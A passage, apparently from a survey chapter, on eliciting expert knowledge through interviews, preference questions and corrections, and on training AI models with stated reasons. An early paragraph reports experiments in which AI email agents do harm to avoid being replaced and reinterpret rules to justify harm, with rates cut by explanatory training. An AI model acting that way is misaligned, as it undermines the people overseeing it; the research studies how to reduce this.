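The two sets of examples may have differed in other ways, since the researchers generated the second set using extra instructions, which they removed before training. A further experiment gives stronger evidence that explanation matters. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, whereas in the tests the AI itself has to act. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples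 resembling the tests, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped a final step that rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on documents about why an AI might prefer certain cheeses. The first copy's documents gave affordability as the reason, and the second's gave American origin. Both copies then learned from identical examples of these preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy tended to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The documents had less effect without the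 examples.

The same method also worked on a more serious problem, AIs doing harm to avoid being replaced. Li and colleagues trained models on documents explaining why an AI should not do this, then on examples of good behaviour in simple conversations. In tests where the AI worked as a company's email agent, the rate of harmful behaviour fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Training without the documents, on examples that included reasoning, left the rates at 48 and 14 per cent. With enough examples, however, the second model did about as well without the documents, so the documents may help most when examples are scarce.

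Detailed rules can provide some of the same benefits as reasons. Li and colleagues compared five bare rules with versions that added either explanations or more specific rules, and both additions reduced harmful behaviour. Explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting their rules to justify harm. In one model, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent with explanations and to 12 per cent with extra rules.

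In all these experiments, the developers chose the reasons, so the reasons were correct by definition. A reason reconstructed for an expert's actions may be wrong, and the cheese experiment suggests that a wrong reason could do harm. A learner trained on the explanation that the accountant copies spreadsheets only to guard against mistakes would do well on any test drawn from the recorded work. But it might stop making copies once the spreadsheet program began to keep old versions, which would leave the auditor without a file.

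## Interview methods that recover expert knowledge

Researchers can question a web designer during a job, but they usually interview experts such as fire commanders afterwards, because a commander can't stop to explain an order. The results of these interviews depend a good deal on the questions. Surgeons who described a cricothyrotomy, for example, mentioned many more steps once an interviewer prompted them.

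### The critical decision method

In the critical decision method, the interviewer asks a commander about one particular fire, because a general question about how to decide when to pull a crew out may get an answer straight from the manual. The method came out of the research on fireground commanders, and *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) sets out the procedure. An interview takes about two hours.

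The interviewer and the expert first choose an incident. Klein and MacGregor look for recent cases, usually from the previous three months, where someone with less experience might have failed. They also welcome cases where the expert made a mistake. A routine fire is less useful because standard procedure explains most of what the commander did.

One chief described a fire from 18 months earlier. A tanker full of jet fuel had overturned and caught fire on a motorway ramp during the morning rush hour, about 15 metres from a second tanker. The chief told the whole story first, because the interviewer interrupts as little as possible at this stage.

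The interviewer and the expert then go back over the incident and build a timeline showing what happened, how long it took and what the expert knew at each point. They often draw a map too. In the tanker fire, the dispatcher had given the wrong location, so the chief drove towards a column of black smoke. On arrival, the chief saw that the tank had torn lengthwise and felt relieved, because an explosion was less likely than if it had split in half. The chief helped the injured driver away and asked what the tanker was carrying. By then, about thirty seconds had passed since the chief arrived.

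A video of those thirty seconds might well show the tear, but a learner could not tell that it mattered or that it made the chief less worried.

On the next pass, the interviewer stops at each point where the expert's understanding changed or where someone could have acted differently. The questions below follow Klein and MacGregor's guide, reworded to address the expert directly.

| Subject | Sample question |
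|---|---|
| Goals | What were you trying to achieve at this point? |
| Cues | What did you see, hear or smell, and what did it tell you? |
| Confidence | How sure were you of that information? |
| Options | What else could you have done? |
| Choice | How did you pick this option? Were you following a rule? |
| Past cases | Did this remind you of another incident? How was it different? |
| Missing information | What would you have liked to know? |
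| What would have differed | What would have happened if you had not given that order? |
| Novices | What might a less experienced officer have done or missed here? |

Asking experts about past cases can uncover reasons that no recording would contain. One commander moved a crowd back from a burning building after remembering an earlier fire in which a billboard's supports burned through and it crashed into the street.

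The questions about options and novices help fill in the list of alternatives that the noisy-rationality formula requires, including some that the expert never thought of but that might have tempted a beginner.

An interviewer could ask the chief hypothetical questions, such as what they would have done if the tank had split in half or the driver had still been trapped inside. The answers would describe situations that the recording doesn't show, and might reveal how the chief weighs a rescue against the crew's safety. But they would be predictions rather than memories, so they are weaker evidence than the chief's account of the fire.

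Klein and MacGregor found that cues were especially hard to elicit when experts had recognised a situation under time pressure, and easier to elicit when they had had time to deliberate. The theory of automated knowledge predicts this difference. The method therefore works least well for the knowledge that is also hardest to get in other ways.

### What neonatal nurses noticed

The best-known evidence that the method can still recover such cues comes from Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's *Critical Decision Method* (1993). They interviewed 17 neonatal intensive care nurses, who averaged 13 years of nursing experience, about how they recognised problems in premature babies, including sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage the organs and kill.

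Each nurse first described, without help, incidents in which their judgment had made a real difference to a baby. In this part, which resembled an ordinary interview, the nurses left out the signs they had relied on or described them vaguely. The interviewers then went back through the incidents with the probes of the critical decision method, and the nurses mentioned significantly more signs. Of the 70 signs that helped nurses identify sick babies correctly, 25 did not appear in the medical research or training literature of the time.

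The comparison slightly favours the probes, because they always came second. Some nurses might have remembered more on a second attempt even if the interviewer had only said "tell me again", though that is less likely to have turned vague impressions into specific signs. A fairer test would have given another group of nurses two ordinary interviews.

A sign that is missing from the literature may not be reliable. Militello cites work in which other nurses judged the findings of such interviews to be accurate, useful and specific. Their agreement is good evidence that nurses recognize the same signs, but they could be mistaken about what those signs indicate.

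Interviews about correct hunches also fail to show how often the same cue appears when nothing is wrong. Suppose 5 per cent of babies on a ward develop a disease, and a certain change of colour appears in 80 per cent of the sick babies and 40 per cent of the healthy ones. Nurses who recall only sick babies will mention the colour in most of their stories, yet a baby with that colour has less than a 10 per cent chance of having the disease. An engineer who gave the colour a large weight because of those stories would produce many false alarms.

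For this reason it helps to ask about failures too. In the study of necrotizing enterocolitis, Militello asked nurses for a case where they correctly suspected the disease, one where they suspected it wrongly, and one where they missed it. Their answers can show which signs have misled experienced nurses, though getting the 40 per cent figure would still require records of healthy babies.

The interviews also gave some idea of the order in which signs matter. Militello divided the incidents into 117 moments at which a nurse's assessment changed, and sorted these by how worried the nurse was. A swollen belly came up in 29 per cent of moments at the lowest level of concern, 45 per cent at the next level and 19 per cent at the highest, when the nurses were responding to other signs.

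### Memory, hindsight and memorable cases

These interview methods depend on what experts remember. Klein and MacGregor report that memory for critical incidents seems good even after a year or more, because the incidents were vivid and the experts had since thought about and discussed them. But those discussions should also concern an interviewer, because a story can change as people retell it.

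The best evidence of reliability comes from repeated interviews. Militello describes a 1987 study in which people reported the same incidents in the same way three and five months after the first interview. The accounts were stable, but they may not have been accurate, since someone who misremembers a fire at the first interview may misremember it the same way five months later.

Hindsight is harder to deal with. A nurse who knows that a baby turned out to be ill may remember worrying earlier than they did. The timeline helps somewhat, because the interviewer keeps asking what the expert knew at each moment. In their guide, Klein and MacGregor tell interviewers to note when each piece of information became available and to check the timeline against incident reports where they exist. A chart can confirm when the nurse called the doctor, but the interviewer still has to rely on the nurse's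 memory for when the worry began.

Because these interviews favor memorable incidents, they provide little information about routine work or how often anything happens. If half of a group's stories involve an explosion, that doesn't mean half of their fires do. This limitation is acceptable for an engineer who also has recordings, because those are mostly of routine work and give a much better idea of frequencies.

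Analysts can also disagree about what an expert's account contains. Militello had two people independently code a fifth of the moments in the nurses' stories and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was about 0.81 for cues and for level of concern, but only 0.50 for the nurses' actions. The low agreement on actions is a little surprising, since they should be the easiest thing to see in a recording.

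### Applied cognitive task analysis

A critical decision interview is difficult to run well. The interviewer has to learn the basics of the job, help the expert find a suitable incident, keep the timeline straight and ask the right question at the right moment. The US Navy wanted a method its own instructors could use, and a team led by Militello spent two and a half years developing applied cognitive task analysis. It has three parts, which people can use together or separately.

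**The task diagram** gives an overview of the task. The interviewer asks the expert to divide the task into three to six steps and say which of them require difficult thinking. This takes 20 minutes or less and shows the interviewer where to spend the remaining time.

**The knowledge audit** asks for short examples of different kinds of skill, such as noticing something abnormal, improvising or working around faulty equipment, instead of a single long story. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) provides a set of questions for it. An interviewer might ask about a time when the expert noticed something that others missed, or disagreed with what the equipment indicated. After each example, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the expert used, and why a beginner would find this hard.

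Hoffman also gives an example of knowledge that official documents leave out. A weather forecaster predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the visible floors of a building. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, pilots would not be able to take off until after lunch. A learner trained on the forecaster's charts and instruments would not have this cue, and an engineer would be unlikely to think of adding a camera pointed at the building.

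In a **simulation interview**, the interviewer gives the expert a scenario to work through, on paper or in a simulator. The expert then lists the main events. For each one, the interviewer asks what the expert thought was going on, which cues mattered, what they did and what mistakes a less experienced person might make.

Memory is much less of a problem when experts are interviewed about a simulation than about an old incident, because the scenario is fresh and the interviewer knows exactly what happened in it. Several experts can also respond to the same events, which makes differences between them easier to interpret. But experts can respond only to the cues in the simulation. When Militello's team tested tourniquet training, the manikins did not bleed, so they lacked some of the main cues.

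To test the three methods, Militello's team gave psychology graduate students a six-hour workshop. Twelve then interviewed firefighters and eleven interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. Raters found that the students had collected accurate and relevant information about the thinking involved in each job. This is encouraging for an engineer with no background in psychology, although it doesn't show that the methods work better than a sensible conversation.

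### Dependence on the interviewer

Expert interviewers also struggle to explain their own skill. *Expertise in Cognitive Task Analysis Interviews* (Koh, Koedinger and colleagues, 2015) analysed transcripts of eight interviews in which one experienced interviewer questioned six biologists about their research. The interviewer used a different method, which concentrates on routine procedures, but also had to find the decisions that experts skip over.

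The interviewer spoke 473 times and most often (171 instances) paraphrased the expert's answer to check it. Sometimes the interviewer proposed a plausible alternative that the expert had not mentioned, which could lead the expert to notice an omitted decision. Verbs such as "determine", "identify" and "decide" often prompted further questions. For example, if a surgeon said "then I determine whether to go on", the interviewer would ask what the choices were and what determined the decision.

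These moves risk leading an expert to accept a tidy paraphrase because it sounds right, as designers may have done with the reasons that *ClearFairy* suggested. Koh and colleagues treat frequent checking as a way to correct the interviewer's misunderstandings, and it surely does that too. Since they studied only one interviewer, their results can't show how much two interviewers would differ with the same expert.

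Interviews are harder to keep consistent in larger studies. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues describe a project in which a large team interviewed 102 anaesthetists after simulated emergencies. They list standardising the interviews across the team among the project's main practical challenges. A fixed script makes interviews easier to compare but leaves less room to follow up an unexpected remark. Another option is to coach the interviewers. For the sepsis project described below, Militello trained clinicians to run the interviews, then read their transcripts and suggested improvements.

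Interviews also take a lot of experts' time. Twenty two-hour interviews take 40 hours, before transcription and coding, and yield perhaps a few dozen incidents, while a program that records computer work can collect thousands of tasks in the background. But one answer can apply to many recordings, so a forecaster who has explained about the tenth floor doesn't need to be asked again about each foggy morning.

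### Training doctors to recognise sepsis

A hospital in Cincinnati used the critical decision method to build training for young doctors. Patterson, Militello and colleagues (2016) explain in *Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training* that shorter training hours had left these doctors with fewer chances to manage critically ill patients.

The team interviewed 14 doctors, from interns to senior faculty, and collected 23 incidents in which a doctor suspected sepsis or someone later discovered it. At least two analysts listed the cues in each incident and agreed on a final list. One important cue was capillary refill, how quickly colour returns to the skin after someone presses it. Doctors judged it in several ways, so the analysts made a separate list of what the doctors looked and felt for.

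The team then wrote six scenarios for the hospital's simulator. Five involved sepsis, including one that at first looked like simple fluid loss, and the sixth involved a heart-rhythm disorder that is easy to mistake for sepsis. Some of the cues the doctors had described are hard to reproduce, so simulators usually leave them out. The team wrapped the manikin's hands and feet in ice to make them cold, played videos of changing skin colour, and used a voice changer so that an instructor could speak as a small child. The simulated patients also got worse slowly, like many of those described in the interviews, whereas existing training tended to start when the patient was already very ill.

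Before using the scenarios for training, the team tested them on 18 doctors, with three sepsis cases each. The doctors recognised sepsis in 19 of the 54 simulations, or 35 per cent. Experts' odds of recognising it were 2.6 times those of novices. If novices recognised a quarter of cases, experts would recognise a little under half. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the data are compatible with experts being much better, no better or somewhat worse.

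This test measured whether the scenarios separate experts from novices, not whether they teach anything. The evidence on teaching is informal. Faculty said trainees had become better at recognising sepsis, and the hospital was still running the scenarios in 45 two-hour sessions a year when Militello asked in 2022. Doctors later missed a series of sepsis cases in units where the trainees did not work. Militello calls this a natural experiment, but those units included surgical wards and wards that specialist nurses covered, so they differed from the others in more than sepsis training.

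### Trials of training in surgery

Controlled trials in surgery better show whether the recovered knowledge is useful. Swaby, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, found 80 studies that used cognitive task analysis to understand clinical decisions, but far fewer studies have measured the effect of teaching the results.

*Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) covers 12 such studies, with 327 participants in all. Ten of the studies were randomised trials. The review combines the trials that reported comparable scores, using the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups.

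| Outcome | Trials combined | Standardised mean difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the procedure | 4 | 1.36 | 0.67 to 2.05 |
| Technical performance, surgical trainees | 4 | 2.06 | 1.17 to 2.96 |
| Technical performance, with a trial of medical students added | 5 | 1.58 | 0.31 to 2.85 |

These are very large effects. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 1.36 means the average trainee from the new course scored higher than about 91 per cent of conventionally trained people, and a difference of 2.06 means higher than about 98 per cent.

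The true effects may well be smaller. The trials were small and their results varied a good deal. Edwards and colleagues rated the overall risk of bias as of some concern, mainly because the trials had no published protocols and might have reported their results selectively. On a research quality scale from 5 to 18, the studies averaged 13.6, which counts as moderate. Only one study got full marks for the validity of its test, which matters because a test that an instructor writes from the new course's list of steps will favour the people who took that course.

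Nearly all the tests used simulators or models. Only one study, on placing a tube in a large vein, reported results for patients. There were no complications in the group with the new training and two in the other group, too few to support any conclusion about safety.

The trainees did better than the medical students. Two trials that included only students found no significant difference in technical performance. Edwards and colleagues suggest that people need some surgical experience before they can use an expert's decisions. This is plausible, but one of the two trials was published without a description of how the task analysis was done, so its course may have been worse.

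The trials support the claim that interviews recover useful knowledge that conventional teaching omits, but they don't show how much of an expert's knowledge the interviews recovered.

### How many experts to interview

Chao and Salvendy tried to measure this in a 1994 study of six expert programmers. They recorded the programmers' actions on difficult troubleshooting tasks, then used several interview methods to find out how much of their work the programmers could explain. The first two columns below show the results. The last column is a calculation of how much six experts would cover together if each explained the amount in the first column and their omissions were unrelated.

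| Type of work | Most that any one expert explained | All six combined | Six experts with unrelated omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 41% | 87% | 96% |
| Debugging | 53% | 88% | 99% |
| Interpretation | 29% | 62% | 87% |

Adding experts clearly helped, but the six together left out more than the last column predicts. They may have tended to omit the same things, or most of them may have explained less than the best one did. For diagnosis, six experts who each explained 29 per cent would also reach about 87 per cent together, even if they had no tendency to omit the same things.

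Chao and Salvendy could compare the interviews with a record of what the programmers did. Without such a record, researchers can still use the overlap between experts' answers to estimate roughly how much is missing. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose that one expert names 20 steps in a procedure and another names 24, with 16 in common. The second expert named 16 of the first one's 20 steps, or 80 per cent. If the second expert also named 80 per cent of all the steps, then 24 is 80 per cent of the total, and the total is 30. In symbols,

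$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 24}{16} = 30$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of steps that the experts named, $m$ is the number they both named and $\hat{N}$ is the estimated total. Together they named $20 + 24 - 16 = 28$ different steps, so about two are missing. The estimate is sensitive to small changes. With 14 steps in common instead of 16, it would be about 34, and the two experts would have named 30 of them.

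The calculation assumes that the second expert is no more likely to omit a step the first omitted than any other step. This is doubtful when knowledge has become automatic. If practice has made the same ten steps so automatic that neither expert mentions them, they will produce exactly the lists above, but the true total will be 40.

The estimate is too low even when the shared tendency is weaker. If a procedure has 15 steps that each expert mentions 90 per cent of the time and 15 that each mentions only 30 per cent of the time, each expert names 18 steps on average, and 13.5 of these are named by both. The estimate is then $18 \times 18 / 13.5 = 24$, when the true total is 30. An analyst would think that one or two steps were missing when seven or eight were. An interviewer can make the underestimate worse by asking both experts the same questions and leaving out a subject such as smell.

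Other errors raise the estimate. Two surgeons' accounts will have fewer steps in common if the surgeons use different techniques, or if they describe the same step in such different words that the analyst counts it twice.

It therefore helps to choose experts who are likely to omit different things, such as surgeons who trained at different hospitals. Someone who learned the procedure two years ago may still notice steps that a veteran no longer notices. A recording can supply the physical steps that every expert forgets to mention, but it makes a poor second list for the capture-recapture formula. Recordings tend to miss decisions and interviews tend to miss automatic movements, so the two lists overlap too little and the estimate comes out too high.

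This evidence doesn't establish a fixed number of experts to interview. Clark's figure of three or four is a reasonable place to start, and an analyst can continue until new interviews add little. But interviews may also stop adding information because the experts all omit the same things.

One way to combine the lists is the Delphi technique, in which experts answer in rounds and revise their answers until they largely agree. Three of the surgical studies that Edwards and colleagues reviewed used a version of it. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) describes a nursing course on sepsis for which critical decision interviews supplied the cues and scenarios, and a Delphi panel decided what to teach and how to teach it. Dividing the work this way seems wise, because a vote is a good way to remove one person's bad habit but can just as easily remove a cue that only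 one person has learned to notice.

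## Learning from comparisons, corrections and behaviour what experts cannot put into words

An expert has to put their answers into words in an interview, but can choose between two options without explaining why. A courier who has never thought about how much it matters to avoid a school can still say which of two routes they would take. Corrections require even less, because the expert only has to object when the learner does something wrong.

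### How a learner chooses a question

Recorded trips on route A fit both a courier who counts only minutes and one who treats passing the school as 60 lost minutes. Suppose the learner considers these objectives equally likely and asks which route the courier would take if A were closed. A courier who counts only minutes should say B, and one who also counts the school penalty should say C. People sometimes misread questions, so suppose the answer matches the courier's objective 90 per cent of the time.

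The courier says C. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by how much better one objective predicts that answer than the other does:

$$\frac{P(\text{penalty} \mid \text{C})}{P(\text{minutes only} \mid \text{C})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 9$$

One answer has moved the odds from even to nine to one, while more trips on A would barely have changed them. A second, independent answer would raise the odds to 81 to one. Repeating the same question might not produce an independent answer, because a courier who misread it once could misread it again.

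In active preference learning, the learner picks the question. It measures its uncertainty about the reward weights $w$ by their entropy $H(w)$, which is one bit for two equally likely objectives, and looks for the question $q$ with the largest expected reduction:

$$\text{gain}(q) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\left[H(w \mid \text{answer})\right]$$

The question about the closed route reduces the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.47, a gain of 0.53. Asking the courier to choose between A and C gains nothing, because both objectives favour A. Asking about two routes the courier finds equally good also gains nothing, because the courier would be equally likely to pick either route under both objectives. The best questions are therefore ones that the expert can answer easily but the learner can't predict.

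If the penalty could be any whole number from 0 to 127 minutes, seven perfectly reliable answers could identify it, each halving the range. At 90 per cent reliability, the learner would need about twice as many. But the courier's time is limited, and much of that precision may be useless. Whether the penalty is 60 or 120 minutes matters only if some closure could make C more than an hour longer than B. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) takes this into account by asking clinicians for a fixed number of comparisons, each chosen for what the answer should reveal about the treatment effect being estimated.

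The closed-route question works because it changes the map. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, automate this step for delivery robots:

1. The learner draws many possible sets of reward weights from its current belief and keeps a few that differ widely.
2. It plans the best route for each set as if those weights were correct.
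3. It calculates the expected gain from asking a person to compare each pair of routes.
4. It repeats this on altered maps, for example with gravel in place of grass, and asks about the most informative pair on any of them.

On simulated grids and street networks, this method found the true weights with fewer questions than earlier methods, and the learned rewards worked better on new maps. The tests assumed that the robot already had a list of the features that mattered. The method could estimate how much the courier minds passing a school, for example, only if that list included schools.

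### Asking about what the demonstrations neglected

Demonstrations can mislead a learner about which questions to ask. For example, someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee might carefully keep the cup away from a laptop but take little care over how close it passes to a person. A learner that takes these demonstrations at face value will infer that distance from people hardly matters, and will then have to use its early questions to correct that mistake.

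*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) avoids this by sorting the features before asking anything. An earlier method detects which features the teacher neglected, and a language model predicts which are irrelevant to the task. The learner keeps its inferences from the demonstrations about the well-demonstrated features, discards those about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the information-gain rule picks questions about them.

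In simulation, this improved the learned behaviour by 13.0 per cent over standard active learning after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. When the learner wrongly classified a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started at a disadvantage.

In some conditions of a study with 12 people, the learner also showed participants which feature it was uncertain about. The corrected starting belief and this explanation each improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it further. The researchers gave the learner the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't test whether it could have found them itself.

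The explanations had a drawback, because a person who attends only to the distance from people gives no information about how to trade that distance against keeping the cup away from the laptop. In the simulations with one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few such questions and then declined. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, while another liked balancing them. Experts' demonstrations often leave out how to balance the features.

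Merker and colleagues compared their participants with a separate group who had physically guided a robot through corrective demonstrations. Answering questions was far less physically demanding, but the difference in overall workload was small enough to be due to chance.

### Corrections as evidence about reward

A correction is a comparison that nobody had to plan. Suppose a learner is driving the courier's van and turns towards School Road, and the courier takes the wheel and follows route C. Methods such as HG-DAgger add the courier's driving to the examples that the learner copies. The learner can also treat the correction as evidence that the courier's path $\xi_{\text{corr}}$ has a higher reward than the path it had planned, $\xi_{\text{plan}}$:

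$$P(\xi_{\text{corr}} \mid R) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta R(\xi_{\text{corr}})\right)}{\exp\left(\beta R(\xi_{\text{corr}})\right) + \exp\left(\beta R(\xi_{\text{plan}})\right)}$$

This is noisy rationality again, with two options, the planned route and the corrected one. The correction only has to improve on the plan, so it needn't be a good route. If the van is already halfway round the corner, the courier may have to make a clumsy detour. A learner that copied the courier would learn to make that detour. With the formula, it would instead learn that even a clumsy detour is better than passing the school.

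Corrections are especially useful for finding limits that experts never had to show. A learner makes mistakes that the expert would not, and can learn from the expert's objections what those mistakes put at risk.

The timing of a correction may also be informative. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They turned each correction into two sets of comparisons. For one set, they assumed that the corrected movement was better than the planned movement at each of 30 matching points. For the other, they assumed that the person thought the robot was doing worse at each step until the correction.

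The researchers then tested whether the learned values could identify where the person wanted the object to go and predict how soon the person would intervene. Comparisons from after the intervention were particularly good for identifying the goal, while comparisons from before it were better for predicting the timing. Combining the two worked well for both, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Shuffling the values made the timing predictions worse, which is some evidence that the gradual decline is real.

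However, the learner was trained with the true goals, so its training was partly practice at identifying goals. The researchers also did not use the learned values to control a robot, so the study doesn't show that the robot would need fewer corrections afterwards.

A learner can badly misread a correction if it has no feature for what prompted the correction. If the courier turns off a road because of a smell of burning, a learner whose only features are minutes and schools may infer that the courier dislikes that road. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes an earlier proposal that gives less weight to corrections that the learner's current hypotheses explain less well. This limits the error but doesn't identify the smell as the cause. An engineer could list these unexplained corrections and ask the expert about them.

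### Combining sources of evidence

Skalse and colleagues explain when adding another kind of data reduces ambiguity. Each source sorts the possible reward functions into groups whose members cannot be distinguished using that source alone. If each of two sources separates some reward functions that the other leaves together, combining them leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone. The courier's trips and the answer about the closed route are two such sources. The table also includes a courier who enjoys passing the school enough to give up ten minutes for it.

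| Penalty for passing the school | Route taken with A open | Answer if A were closed |
|---|---|---|
| −10 minutes | B | B |
| 0 minutes | A | B |
| 60 minutes | A | C |

With both the trips and the answer, we can tell penalties of 0, 60 and −10 apart. The trips alone can't separate 0 from 60, and the answer alone can't separate 0 from −10.

Skalse and colleagues add that most sources seem to have similar ambiguities if the environment stays the same. The answer in the table helps because it is about a different environment, where A is closed.

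Comparisons can reveal more if the learner may ask about parts of a trip. In the earlier level-crossing example, the learner could not tell from watching the courier whether a lowered barrier carried the correct penalty of 4 minutes, or whether the reward function subtracted 14 and added back 10 when the barrier was up. The learner can ask whether the courier would rather wait at a lowered barrier or spend 6 extra minutes on the road. Waiting is better under the correct reward function, but worse under the distorted one. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons between any possible pieces of behaviour determine the reward of every possible step. If the learner can compare only whole trips from their starting points, it still cannot detect potential shaping.

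As with demonstrations, we can infer how much better one option is than another only from the expert's mistakes. The proof assumes that these mistakes follow the noisy-rationality formula exactly, but no real expert's mistakes do.

With little data, demonstrations have an advantage because each one rules out many possible reward functions. On a small task in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, five demonstrations ruled out the most and five emergency stops the fewest, with five comparisons and five corrections in between. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most. This suggests beginning with demonstrations and using comparisons for what they leave open. But *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) warns that a learner trained on demonstrations and then adjusted on comparisons may forget information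 that was only in the demonstrations.

None of this helps if the answers reflect something other than the expert's objective. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes the log odds $\ell_{ij}$ that a person picks option $i$ over option $j$ as

$$\ell_{ij} = \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j) + \eta_{ij}$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the options' rewards, $\beta_{ij}$ is how much attention the person pays to the difference, and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default, meaning a tendency to pick one option without thinking. For any rewards whatever, some set of defaults makes the formula fit the answers perfectly. A courier who picks C nine times in ten may want to avoid the school, or may simply be used to saying C. More answers to the same questions can't settle this. Showing the options in a different order would expose a habit of picking the one on the left, but not a habit attached to C itself.

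### Tutoring rules that a language model extracted from behaviour

Comparisons and corrections take up experts' time, but many organisations already have records of experts at work. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could read such records and write down the rules behind the experts' work.

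The records came from online maths lessons for children in the first to fifth grades. Each excerpt ended with a child's mistake and was followed by a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given instead. An earlier team had interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and used the interviews to produce a framework with three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it. Each step had a list of options.

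Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of these conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of decisions. One typical result had eight steps, such as acknowledging the student's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote rules without seeing any conversations, and rules based on the conversations but limited to three steps.

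In the first study, GPT-4o used each set of rules to reply to 122 new mistakes. In the second, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths read one set of rules or none, then replied to five mistakes each. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and scored its own replies for how human they sounded. The table gives average scores relative to the experts' own replies.

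| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies | Novices' replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | −0.84 |
| Rules written without conversations | +0.39 | −0.48 |
| Framework from expert interviews | +0.43 | −0.43 |
| Rules from conversations, three steps | +0.58 | −0.46 |
| Rules from conversations, any length | +0.68 | +0.09 |

The unrestricted rules from conversations beat the interview framework by statistically significant margins, 0.246 points for the model and 0.517 for the novices. Cho and colleagues conclude that experts know more than they can articulate and that a language model can recover some of this unspoken knowledge from their behaviour.

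Most of the improvement was in tone. In the model's replies, the advantage over the interview framework was 0.448 points for caring, 0.119 for sounding human and 0.170 for usefulness. Among novices, it was 0.818 for caring and about 0.2 for usefulness. Neither usefulness result was statistically significant.

The expert tutors could probably say that children need encouragement. The interview framework includes "Encourage the student" and "Motivate the student", but as two options in long lists. The extracted rules tell the tutor to begin by acknowledging the student's effort. About 60 per cent of replies by novices who had these rules opened with a phrase such as "Good try", compared with about 40 per cent of replies by those who had the rules written without conversations. The framework's layout may therefore explain much of its lower score. When the extracted rules also had to fit into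 three steps, they did not do significantly better than the framework in either study.

GPT-4o's own knowledge is another possible explanation, because its rules did about as well as the interview framework even when it had seen none of the experts' conversations. When GPT-4o did see the conversations, the model's replies scored 0.284 points higher. That increase is better evidence that GPT-4o learned something from the experts' behaviour than the comparison with the interviews is.

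Cho and colleagues also tried general tutoring tips from two university websites. Overall, the tips scored about as well as the extracted rules. They did well on caring but were 0.404 and 0.603 points worse than the rules on usefulness. GPT-4o may therefore have learned something specific from the conversations about responding to maths mistakes, although that wasn't where the rules had their clearest advantage over the interviews.

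All these results depend on GPT-4o's scoring. Cho and colleagues checked it against eight people with tutoring experience, who rated 40 replies without knowing where they came from. The correlation between the two rankings (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, which matters more for learning. Results were broadly similar when another company's model scored the same replies, and when two Claude models carried out the whole process for the first study. An older, weaker model did not benefit from the rules.

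GPT-4o also scored level with the expert teachers when it had no guidance, and 0.68 points above them with the extracted rules. Its replies may really have been better, but the experts had written theirs before Cho and colleagues changed the definition of usefulness to penalise giving away the answer. The experts also had no reason to include praise in every message. A good teacher may leave out "Great effort!" with a child who has already heard it five times, and lose points as a result. If the scoring misses what makes experts good, a higher score is weak evidence that the rules captured their expertise. Measuring what the children learned would be a much better test, but the study did not do that.

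### Preferences that stated criteria miss

Cho and colleagues turned behaviour into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask how much this loses. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments people had made in ordinary life, such as accepting a paper, merging code or voting for a joke. They used these to build 42 prediction tasks in seven fields.

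For each task, they measured the gap as follows:

1. Four automated methods propose criteria that might predict which texts people preferred. One criterion for stories is that the text doesn't stumble when read aloud.
2. A program or a language model scores every text on each criterion.
3. One model learns to predict people's judgments from those scores alone.
4. Another model, which the researchers call the full model, learns from the text itself together with the scores.
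5. The difference in accuracy between the two models is the articulability gap.

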